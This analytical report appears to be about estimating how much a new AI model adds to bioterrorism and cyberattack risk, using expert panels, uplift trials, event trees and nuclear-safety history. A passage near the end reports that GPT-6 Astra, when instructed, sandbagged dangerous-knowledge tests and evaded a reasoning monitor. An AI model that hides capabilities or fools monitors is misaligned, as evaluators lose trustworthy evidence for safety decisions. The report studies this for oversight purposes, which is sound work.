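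The fall from 0.3% to 0.2% is ten times the regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000. People who answer in tenths of a percent cannot express a difference as small as the limit, so the regulator cannot measure the model's effect by asking for the risk with and without it and subtracting. The regulator would do better to ask by what factor the model raises the risk, or to ask about a single step of the event tree, where people can easily express a change from 10% to 30%.

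### Turning many answers into one

Suppose the three members of a panel answer 0.005%, 0.3% and 1%, which are the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from the second study. The arithmetic mean of their answers is 0.44%, the median is 0.3%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.11%. The table shows what happens when one member gives a more extreme answer.

| Answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
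|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.44% | 0.3% | 0.11% |
| 0.005%, 0.3%, 10% | 3.4% | 0.3% | 0.25% |
| 0.00005%, 0.3%, 1% | 0.43% | 0.3% | 0.025% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer and hardly changes if the lowest becomes a hundred times lower. The geometric mean is sensitive to both very high and very low answers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. The median leaves out extreme answers, which removes careless ones but also any from a lone expert who has noticed something important.

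The appropriate mean depends on why the experts disagree. They may hold rival theories, only one of which is right. If the regulator thinks each of the three is equally likely to be right, the chance of the event is the arithmetic mean, by the same reasoning that gave 1.1 in 10,000 for the assessor who was 90% sure of a much lower figure. The experts may instead be making rough estimates from the same evidence, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. If the true figure is 0.1% and two experts answer 0.01% and 1%, the geometric mean is exactly right and the arithmetic mean is about five times too high.

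Real panels probably disagree for both reasons. But for rare attacks, much of the disagreement is over substantive questions, such as whether anyone capable of an attack wants to carry one out, and this favours the arithmetic mean. A regulator who uses it needs to examine the highest answers closely, because they largely determine the result.

The choice of pooling rule can decide whether a model passes. If everyone agrees that the new model would raise the risk by a twentieth, the added chance is 2.2 in 10,000 by the arithmetic mean, 1.5 by the median and 0.6 by the geometric mean. Only the geometric mean would put the model within the limit. The regulator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the answers. Pooling the published quartiles as if they were three people's answers would not be enough, because a quarter of the respondents answered 1% or more, and a few very high answers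 among them could push the arithmetic mean of the whole panel far above 0.44%.

### The Lugar survey, two decades later

An older elicitation has had time to meet the facts. In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 security experts, and 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, reported these estimates for the following ten years:

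| Type of attack | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack anywhere in the world | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 15% | 30.5% |
| Radiological attack affecting a major portion of a city | 40% | 39.8% |

Booker and colleagues, writing in 2024, counted no such attack since the survey. One decade without an attack is weak evidence that the experts were wrong. A decade without a nuclear attack had a 99% probability under a 1% forecast and a 70.8% probability under a 29.2% forecast, so it favours the lower forecast by only 1.4 to 1. Purely as an illustration, Booker and colleagues also treated the spread of answers as a starting belief and updated it on the absence of a nuclear attack, which lowered the average from 29.2% to 23.2%.

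A longer record and more kinds of attack provide a better test of the estimates. Lugar put the combined chance of any of the four attacks within ten years at "as much as 70%", which implies about a 30% chance that none would occur. Booker and colleagues also calculated the chance of four successive five-year periods without a given type of attack. It is 52% if the chance of an attack in each period is 15%, but only 4% if it is 55%. The record is strong evidence against the most alarmed respondents, provided that their five-year estimates would also have applied to later periods. Booker and colleagues judge that nearly everyone should have answered below 10%. This seems too harsh on the nuclear median, since an event with a 20% chance fails to occur four times out of five.

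The survey had other faults that a regulator can avoid. It did not say how many deaths counted as "numerous fatalities", so people can dispute even the conclusion that no such attack happened. The median estimate for a chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which implies no added risk in the second five years. Almost all respondents answered almost all the questions, though none could have been an expert in every subject.

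Lugar warned that the survey was not "a scientific poll of the entire national security community". Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it up to mid-2023, and 105 of them still used or praised its results without rejecting its methods. Thirty-seven gave an average or median, but only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. A regulator who publishes a pooled figure should expect people to repeat it without the range.

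### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Finding out who is good at forecasting rare attacks would take thousands of years, so the usual substitute is to trust people who forecast ordinary events well. The 2022 tournament offers the best evidence on whether this works, because the same people answered questions about both.

The tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, reports in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the experts gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance and the superforecasters 1%. The relative gap was wider for extinction caused by pathogens, which experts on biological risk put at about 1% and superforecasters at 0.012%. Participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues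 (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

Part of the disagreement about biological weapons again came from the choice of reference class. Forecasters differed on whether to count only confirmed and successful attacks, or also suspected and failed ones. Most counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave a historical rate of zero for most of the questions.

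By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. This is good evidence for using a panel, though most of the 38 questions were nothing like the regulator's.

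Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. Both accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave estimates across the range, so the regulator could not use the scores to decide which estimates to believe.

Both groups also underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI did reach that level by then. This matters to the regulator because the risk from a new model depends partly on how capable AI becomes. The superforecasters' general caution made their forecasts more accurate for the laboratory trial, where AI helped less than people expected, but less accurate for the mathematics questions, where AI improved faster than expected.

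Ordinary scoring also rewards low estimates of rare events for a long time, whether or not they are right. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and another gives each 1 in 1,000. Even if the second is correct, there is a 90% chance that none happens in the first year, in which case the first forecaster will score better. This partly explains the success of the "no change" formula in the tournament, since many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur.

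Forecasting skill probably helps with some parts of the problem. People who are careful about base rates and detail should be better than others at estimating how often plots occur or whether a novice can finish a task, and the trial's results are mild evidence for this. There is no comparable evidence that they can tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. This is a reason to use panels to estimate the steps of an event tree, where researchers can sometimes check the answers, and to rely less on the panels' estimates of the final probability.

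### Anchoring, small probabilities and the choice of panel

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), a study of forecasts in public health, lists it with overconfidence among the weaknesses of expert judgement. Anchoring also makes agreement hard to interpret. In Parry and colleagues' study, the respondents' second estimates fell within a much narrower range than their first, which the researchers took as a sign that the new information had built consensus. But the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, and people who anchor on the group's median would also converge, whether or not it was accurate. The best remedy is to collect and keep everyone's independent first answers. The organisers could also show half the panel only the trial result and see whether that half converges as much as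 the other.

Very small probabilities are harder to elicit. The organisers of the 2022 tournament also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages. The organisers later gave members of the same group examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The examples may have lowered the answers, and a percentage scale may raise them. Experts with settled views and forecasters used to working with odds should be less easily swayed, but even a much smaller effect would be far larger than the regulator's limit. Karger concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

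People also answer "50%" when they mean that they do not know. In the Lugar survey, 12% of the answers about attacks fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring bands. If a tenth of a panel answers 50% out of ignorance and everyone else answers 1 in 10,000, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring subjective probabilities*, found that people give fewer 50% answers when they mark a visual scale than when they write a number. However, a visual scale from 0 to 100% is too coarse to show 1 in 10,000, so the regulator would need a scale on which each step is a factor of ten.

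The strongest reply to these doubts is that a regulator who approves or blocks a model without asking experts is still relying on a guess about the risk. Karger argues that written forecasts at least let people see where they disagree. The regulator can also test whether wording affects the answers by asking half the panel for a percentage and the other half for odds. If the two halves differ by a factor of 100, the panel's answers cannot support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

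Selection bias is harder to correct. Booker and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Huemer, who argued that the people most inclined to worry about security threats are the most likely to become security experts. The 2022 tournament recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams cautions that these experts are unlikely to represent the field. The group was also small, with 14 experts on biological risk answering the first survey about catastrophic pathogens and seven answering the last.

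Experts may be concerned because of what they know, and a panel that excluded everyone who had chosen to study the danger would know very little about it. Superforecasters provide a partial check because the organisers chose them for their forecasting record rather than their interest in the subject. In the 2025 study their answers were close to the experts', which makes it less likely that the experts' worry alone produced the rise to 1.5%. In the 2022 tournament, however, the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from pathogens differed by a factor of about 80. A regulator could invite both groups, let people with opposing views nominate some of the experts, and publish each group's answers separately, so that readers can see how much the final figure depends on who was asked.

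## Turning a test of an AI model into a change in risk

Panels can estimate the risk from AI in general, but the regulator has to decide about one model. Most of the evidence about that model comes from tests, such as those that measure how many laboratory problems it can solve. An analyst has to convert a test score into uplift, the uplift into additional successful attacks, and those attacks into deaths.

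### A method in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide this work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and means of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attempt succeeds, and the damage if all of them do.
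3. Estimate these quantities for a world with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose test scores or other measurements that could indicate how much an AI model helps.
5. Ask experts how each level of score would change the estimates.
6. Combine everything into an overall risk.

In the invented event tree, the third step gives the baseline of 1 in 20,000 a year. If the regulator then chooses a test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts might judge that a model scoring above 50% would triple a group's chance of obtaining the means. That would put the added chance exactly at the limit.

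The experts give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then combines many random draws from these ranges, as in the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible risks instead of a single number.

Murray and colleagues have applied the method mainly to cyberattacks, where analysts can check the results to some extent. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded yearly damage stays flat, the model is wrong somewhere. For biological weapons, Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the yearly probability of an attack. But for attacks that kill 100,000 people, the 80-year record gives a bound of 3.7% a year, which is 370 times the regulator's limit.

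The fifth step is probably the hardest. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The score alone doesn't show whether a beginner with o3 could work like a virologist or wouldn't know what to ask it, so experts might reach either conclusion.

Uplift measured in a test does not raise risk by the same factor. Forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study put the chance of a human-caused outbreak at only twice as high if a future laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift. Such outbreaks also have other causes, which help for novices would hardly affect.

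### Righetti's model, input by input

Righetti does the full calculation for one kind of attack, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI has crossed two capability thresholds and nobody has added safeguards. AI crosses the first if a randomised trial finds that it enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) to make a complex virus. It crosses the second if it helps produce attack plans that an expert panel judges satisfactory.

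Four of the model's six inputs differ between groups of people. The table lists them, with an arrow where AI changes the value.

| Group | Number of people | Able to make the virus | Get past police and other controls | Attempts a year per million able people | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 | 0.12% → 0.24% |
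| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 33% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.04% → 0.87% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 33% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01% → 0.26% |

The fifth input is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at 20% for every group. The sixth is the number of deaths if it does, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million.

The last column multiplies Righetti's rounded values. Of the 20 million STEM graduates, 1%, or 200,000, could make the virus today, and a third of those, or 66,000, would also get past the controls. At 0.03 attempts per million people, they make about 0.002 attempts a year. A fifth of these start an epidemic, so the chance of an epidemic is about 0.04% a year.

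The three groups add up to 0.17% before the change and 1.4% after. Righetti's figures, which come from simulations, are 0.15% and 1.05%. The original table labels the 67% and 33% as the shares who would be "caught or stopped". Read literally, they would give 2.4% after the change, much further from the published 1.05%, so the table here uses them as the shares who get through.

Technical ability accounts for most of the increase. The simple multiplication would give 0.81% if AI raised only the share of people able to make the virus, and 0.23% if it raised only the frequency of attempts. STEM graduates contribute about 70% of the rise. Today most of the risk in the model comes from a small number of PhDs, and AI shifts it to a much larger group whose members are each far less likely to make an attempt.

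The inputs that AI changes most are not necessarily the most uncertain ones. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance today runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a factor of 70. The range for the number of capable people is a factor of about 18, and the range for the chance of an epidemic is a factor of 4. If their errors were independent, these two inputs together would give a range of only about a factor of 24. Much of the remaining uncertainty must therefore come from how often capable people try, which depends on motives that no test of an AI model can measure.

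Together, the two thresholds add 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, or 90 in 10,000, which is 90 times the regulator's limit. Nearly all of this increase counts toward the limit, because Righetti gives only about a 5% chance that an epidemic would kill fewer than 100,000 people. If the yearly chances with and without AI are both at the lower ends of their 90% ranges, the chance rises from 0.02% to 0.15%, an increase of 13 times the limit. At the upper end of its range, the chance with AI is almost 13%.

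Those figures also understate the average. If the central values are medians, as they are in Righetti's chart of deaths, and the uncertainty follows a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, the means are about 0.35% and 2.6%. A regulator who applies the limit to the mean, as American nuclear regulators do, would then find that the added chance is about 230 times the limit instead of 90 times.

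Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range of about 1,200 to 305,000 for the higher figure. A third capability, help with discovering dangerous viruses, could raise expected deaths to 50,000 a year.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis and gave their own estimates. Their medians were lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The increase of half a percentage point in the yearly chance is still 50 times the limit. The reviewers may have anchored on Righetti's estimates, so their agreement with Righetti is weaker evidence than it would be if they had made their estimates independently.

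The estimate is conditional, so it is not evidence that any existing model adds 90 in 10,000, but it does show how small an increase the limit permits. With a baseline of 0.15% a year, a model that adds 1 in 10,000 raises the risk by only about 7%.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Parry and colleagues' panel had tried to predict the result of a trial that is close to the test in Righetti's first threshold. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, on which Righetti is a senior author, reports that 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model parts of the work of making a virus. The organisers gave them equipment and goals but no instructions.

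A statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off. Assessors did not know which group had produced the work.

Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

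Righetti's threshold is a difference in percentage points. A standard 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the same counts, runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. So the trial is moderate evidence that mid-2025 models had not reached the ten-point threshold, at least with users like these. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result similarly, as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect".

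The interval is wide because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measurements were more favourable to AI. The group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the group with AI than in the group without it. After seeing the data, the researchers pooled the results in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success in a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they chose it late, but it uses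 far more of the data.

If a 1.4-fold effect applied equally to everyone's ability to make the virus in Righetti's model, the yearly chance would rise from 0.15% to about 0.21%, an increase six times the regulator's limit. If the effect were 0.74, the bottom of the range, AI would make people less likely to succeed and so lower the risk. The trial therefore cannot show whether a mid-2025 model would pass.

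A larger trial wouldn't solve this, because researchers would need about 50,000 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% improvement on a success rate of 6.6%. Trials can show whether uplift is large and replace guesses with measurements in part of an event tree, but they cannot confirm that a model is within a limit this strict.

The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so a real attempt would be harder in these respects. But the participants had only eight weeks, while an attacker might have years, and they could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help.

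### Results since the trial

The effects are much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study of 10 people without a scientific background and 47 with scientific training and programming experience, none specialists in biology. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale Labs, which ran the study with SecureBio, says that the AI-assisted novices also outperformed trained experts on several tests.

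The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between 4.16 and 0.79 (or 1.4) is only a rough measure of how much less a model helps with laboratory work than with computer tasks. The gap is still a good reason not to put an uplift measured on a computer straight into an event tree. Applying a factor of 4.16 to everyone's ability in Righetti's model would give an added chance of about 47 in 10,000, compared with 6 in 10,000 using the laboratory estimate.

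Opinions differ on why the help was lost. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing a task and can hardly learn from text. If this is the main barrier, better models may not change much. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with untrained employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, starts from the view that skill is often a bigger obstacle than knowledge. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The researchers also found that participants who used AI more did no better at the only task for which they could make this comparison.

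The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the trial's conversations and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials from a list before doing the practical work. The original analysis recorded that 56 people with AI had chosen correctly, of whom only 12 (21%) completed the task. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41%.

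That figure is probably too high for novices in general, because people who sort out the advice correctly may also be better in the laboratory. But choosing materials from a list requires no manual skill, so a lack of practice cannot explain the failures there. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. In a related article, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on lack of laboratory experience for security. Both articles come from SecureBio, which works to reduce biological risks, but the count of wrong materials comes from the participants' own notebooks.

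The newest models have been through many tests, but the results available so far include no comparable trial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, gives these scores on four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI trains the model to refuse some questions, and the "adjusted" column counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Score | Adjusted score | OpenAI's indicative threshold |
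|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in virology | 56% | 63% | 31% |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 41% | 45% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% | 90% | 80% |
| Practical troubleshooting, open-ended | above the threshold | above the threshold | not listed here |

OpenAI treats the model as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. This rating means the model might give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, though OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion. On the multiple-choice test, the model scores above or below the threshold depending on how OpenAI counts refusals. The adjusted score is safer to use if users might get round the refusals, but it assumes the model would have answered every refused question correctly.

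GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November with the same "High" rating for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found it highly capable, but with mixed changes from earlier models rather than a clear improvement. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a new exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out on its own, using harmless organisms. This test is closer to real work than a multiple-choice question, but the simulation leaves out the practical handling that gave the novices trouble.

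Help for experts may matter more than help for novices. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* concluded that an earlier OpenAI model gave experts meaningful uplift, although the experts still had to supply judgement. In Righetti's model, a PhD who can make the virus is ten times as likely to try as a STEM graduate with the same ability, and twice as likely to get past the controls. An analyst who tests only novices leaves out the group that contributes most of the baseline risk.

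### A common formula for cyberattacks and biology

Anterola and colleagues tried in July 2026 to put the companies' different capability thresholds on a common scale. They start from the three-term product described earlier, which gives the expected yearly harm from each type of attack:

E[H] = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts, P is the chance of success and h is the harm per success. The calculation adds up the difference AI makes across all types of attack, and multiplies the harm with AI by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, lower if only vetted customers can use the model, and possibly higher if anyone can download it.

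For cyberattacks, they estimate that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, would add about $68 billion of harm a year. Their baseline is an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack and chose the remaining values themselves, including the effect of AI and of each form of release. They call these values illustrative priors, to be replaced when better evidence exists.

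All the dollar figures are proportional to the baseline, so the tenfold range means the $68 billion figure could be anywhere from $14 billion to $136 billion, even if the other inputs are exact. The calculation also leaves out how AI helps defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

Anterola and colleagues' firmest conclusion is that public access adds more than $1 billion of harm a year, a reference point they take from California's SB 53. This holds over the whole range, but it is less informative than it seems because $1 billion is only 0.2% of the baseline, so almost any noticeable uplift would exceed it. As they acknowledge, the figure in the law is for a single incident, whereas about 73% of their total comes from common crimes such as phishing, most of them individually small. A model could add $68 billion of such harm without making any mass-casualty attack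 more likely.

They decline to give a number for biology. In cyberattacks, they argue, each term of the formula has some connection to observed events, so analysts can find and correct wrong estimates. In biology, the number of sophisticated attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often one succeeds, and the death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three terms, but there are no events to check their estimates against.

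The available tests also cover the wrong stages of an attack. Models now score close to the maximum on questions about planning, but no widely accepted test covers the late, practical stages. An event tree multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage, so the effect of AI help depends on how likely a stage was to succeed without it. Perfect help at a stage that already succeeds half the time can at most double the final probability, while help at a stage that succeeds 1 time in 50 could raise it up to fiftyfold. Large uplift at the easy stages may therefore change the risk only slightly, and a test that omits the hardest stages could miss a large change.

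Anthropic came closest to testing the whole chain in trials that measured how much its models improved people's written plans. Plans improved 1.82-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold with Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 did slightly worse. The trials were small and reported without confidence intervals, so Anterola and colleagues caution that both the rise and the fall may be noise. They conclude that biology still lacks the measurements needed to set even a minimum trigger for safeguards.

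Righetti had published an estimate for biology the year before, and Righetti's position is closer to that of Anterola and colleagues than it appears. The estimate's range spans a factor of 70 or more, and Anterola and colleagues would correctly say that no record of attacks can narrow it. The usefulness of such an estimate depends on the decision. If a model had clearly crossed both of Righetti's thresholds, a regulator could refuse it on this estimate, because even the lower ends of the two ranges imply a rise of 13 times the limit. For a model with an uplift between 0.74 and 2.62, the estimate supports neither approval nor refusal.

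### What a test can miss

OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more. Anterola and colleagues cite an evaluation of cyberattacks in which models gained up to 59% when testers allowed them ten times as much text to work with, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A determined attacker may use more computing on one attempt than a tester uses on each question.

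Tests of a model with its safeguards measure something different from tests without them. SecureBio examined several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. An early version with only the external filters off rarely refused requests in a test about evading security screening. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. Versions with all the safeguards on had refused throughout, so a regulator who saw only those results would not have known that the model's own refusals, one of the two layers of protection, were weak.

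The choice of users also affects the result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. An average over all participants can hide a few who gain a great deal. Those few could account for most of the added risk, because the same capable people tend to succeed at one step after another.

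A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for Opus 4.6's lower result. OpenAI tested whether it could detect deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging. On a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 84.8% normally and 68.9% when told to do badly. The deliberate mistakes would have put the model below a capability threshold of, say, 75%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read its written reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same program caught nearly all of those from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

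These experiments show that the model can hide its ability, but not that it does so unprompted. When OpenAI told the model to underperform and mentioned the monitoring, but did not ask it to hide anything, the model did not try to conceal what it was doing. However, OpenAI concludes that if the model did try to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Removing the safeguards before testing solves the problem of refusals, but it does not show whether the model is trying to do well.

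As a rough calculation, suppose the tests find no uplift, but there is a 10% chance that the model could still add the 90 in 10,000 of Righetti's estimate. The expected addition is then 9 in 10,000, nine times the limit. To approve the model, the regulator would have to be about 99% sure that the tests had not missed an uplift of that size.

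## Checking how far the estimate can be trusted

Besides missing an uplift, experts may misjudge a step, overlook a route or make an arithmetic error, and the regulator can't wait for attacks to reveal the mistake. Some of the best evidence on how accurate such risk estimates are comes from nuclear power and the American space shuttle. In both cases, people estimated the chance of a disaster with little experience to go on, and operators then ran the machines for decades.

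### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

In the early 1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission considered calculating the chance of a reactor accident from the failure rates of individual parts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one adviser asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

The commission went ahead, and its successor, the NRC, published the *Reactor Safety Study* in 1975, after about 60 people had worked on it for three years. The study put the chance that a reactor's core would melt at about 1 in 20,000 a year, give or take a factor of five. For 100 reactors together, it put the chance of an accident that quickly killed 1,000 or more people at 1 in a million a year, the same as for a meteorite strike that killed as many. Reactors of this kind had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt.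 That record is consistent with any melt rate up to about 1 in 70 a year, so the study's much lower rate came entirely from calculation.

After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low, but believed the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed scarce data, poor statistics and the difficulty of accounting for failures with a shared cause.

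For example, the study team had to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. Each rod has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, it is 1 in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, 1 in a billion. An ordinary average would have given 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the team's procedure "boggles the mind", and preferred to report bounds when the data could not support a single number.

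Defenders of the study answered that it was probably too pessimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high, but also that its error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13. The two sides disagreed about the direction of the error but largely agreed that the study had claimed too much precision.

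In January 1979, the NRC announced that it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Assuming American plants had run for 500 reactor-years by then, the study's central estimate implied a 2.5% chance of at least one melt, and the top of its range implied 12%. The accident is therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low, but one accident can't show by how much.

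### Counting the meltdowns

By 2011 there was far more reactor operating experience to count. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, found 10 core melts in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, or 1 in 1,450. They compared this with a 2008 industry estimate of 1 in 50,000 for American reactors, which is about 34 times lower. The second and third rows of the table apply other definitions to the same record, to show how much the observed rate depends on the method of counting.

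| Method | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| All melts, with Fukushima as one event | 1 in 1,450 |
| All melts, with Fukushima as three | 1 in 1,210 |
| Only Chernobyl and Fukushima, as one event each | 1 in 7,250 |
| Rate for 2011, if the rate has fallen steadily | 1 in 31,000 |
| *Reactor Safety Study* estimate, 1975 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Industry estimate, 2008 | 1 in 50,000 |

Three reactors melted down at Fukushima after the same earthquake and tsunami. The safety studies estimate the chance that a given reactor melts down, so counting all three gives the closer comparison. Counting them as one event makes sense for estimating how often disasters begin. The choice changes the rate by only a fifth.

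Whether reactors have become safer matters much more. Most of the core melts happened early, when there were few reactors, and most were in designs that the American study did not cover, such as gas-cooled ones. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque therefore fitted a rate that falls by the same percentage every year, about 11%. This brings the rate for 2011 close to the industry's figures. However, the result depends heavily on Fukushima. Adding that accident to the data raised the constant rate by only 8% but more than tripled the falling rate. In the model they preferred, which gives recent years more weight, it raised the estimate tenfold.

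The record is strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 50,000 over the whole history of nuclear power, but it can't rule out that rate for today's reactors. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, found that estimates still disagreed. For 400 reactors, past events suggested a major accident every 25 years, while safety studies suggested one every 2,500 years.

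The sociologist John Downer is more critical. His *Fukushima and the institutional invisibility of nuclear disaster* (The Ecologist, 2014) contrasts historical accident rates of 1 in 1,300 to 1 in 3,600 with a manufacturer's claim of 1 in 1.6 million for a new reactor. His *Disowning Fukushima* (2013) argues that accounts of the accident routinely let risk experts "disown" it by explaining why a failure in Japan should not count against assessments elsewhere.

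Some of these explanations may be correct, since a failure in a 1960s gas-cooled reactor is weak evidence about the safety of a modern water-cooled one. But people usually offer them after the accident. If an assessor can exclude every failure because its circumstances were unusual, no accident could contradict the estimate. Assessors can avoid this by writing down beforehand which events would count against the estimate.

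### The shuttle

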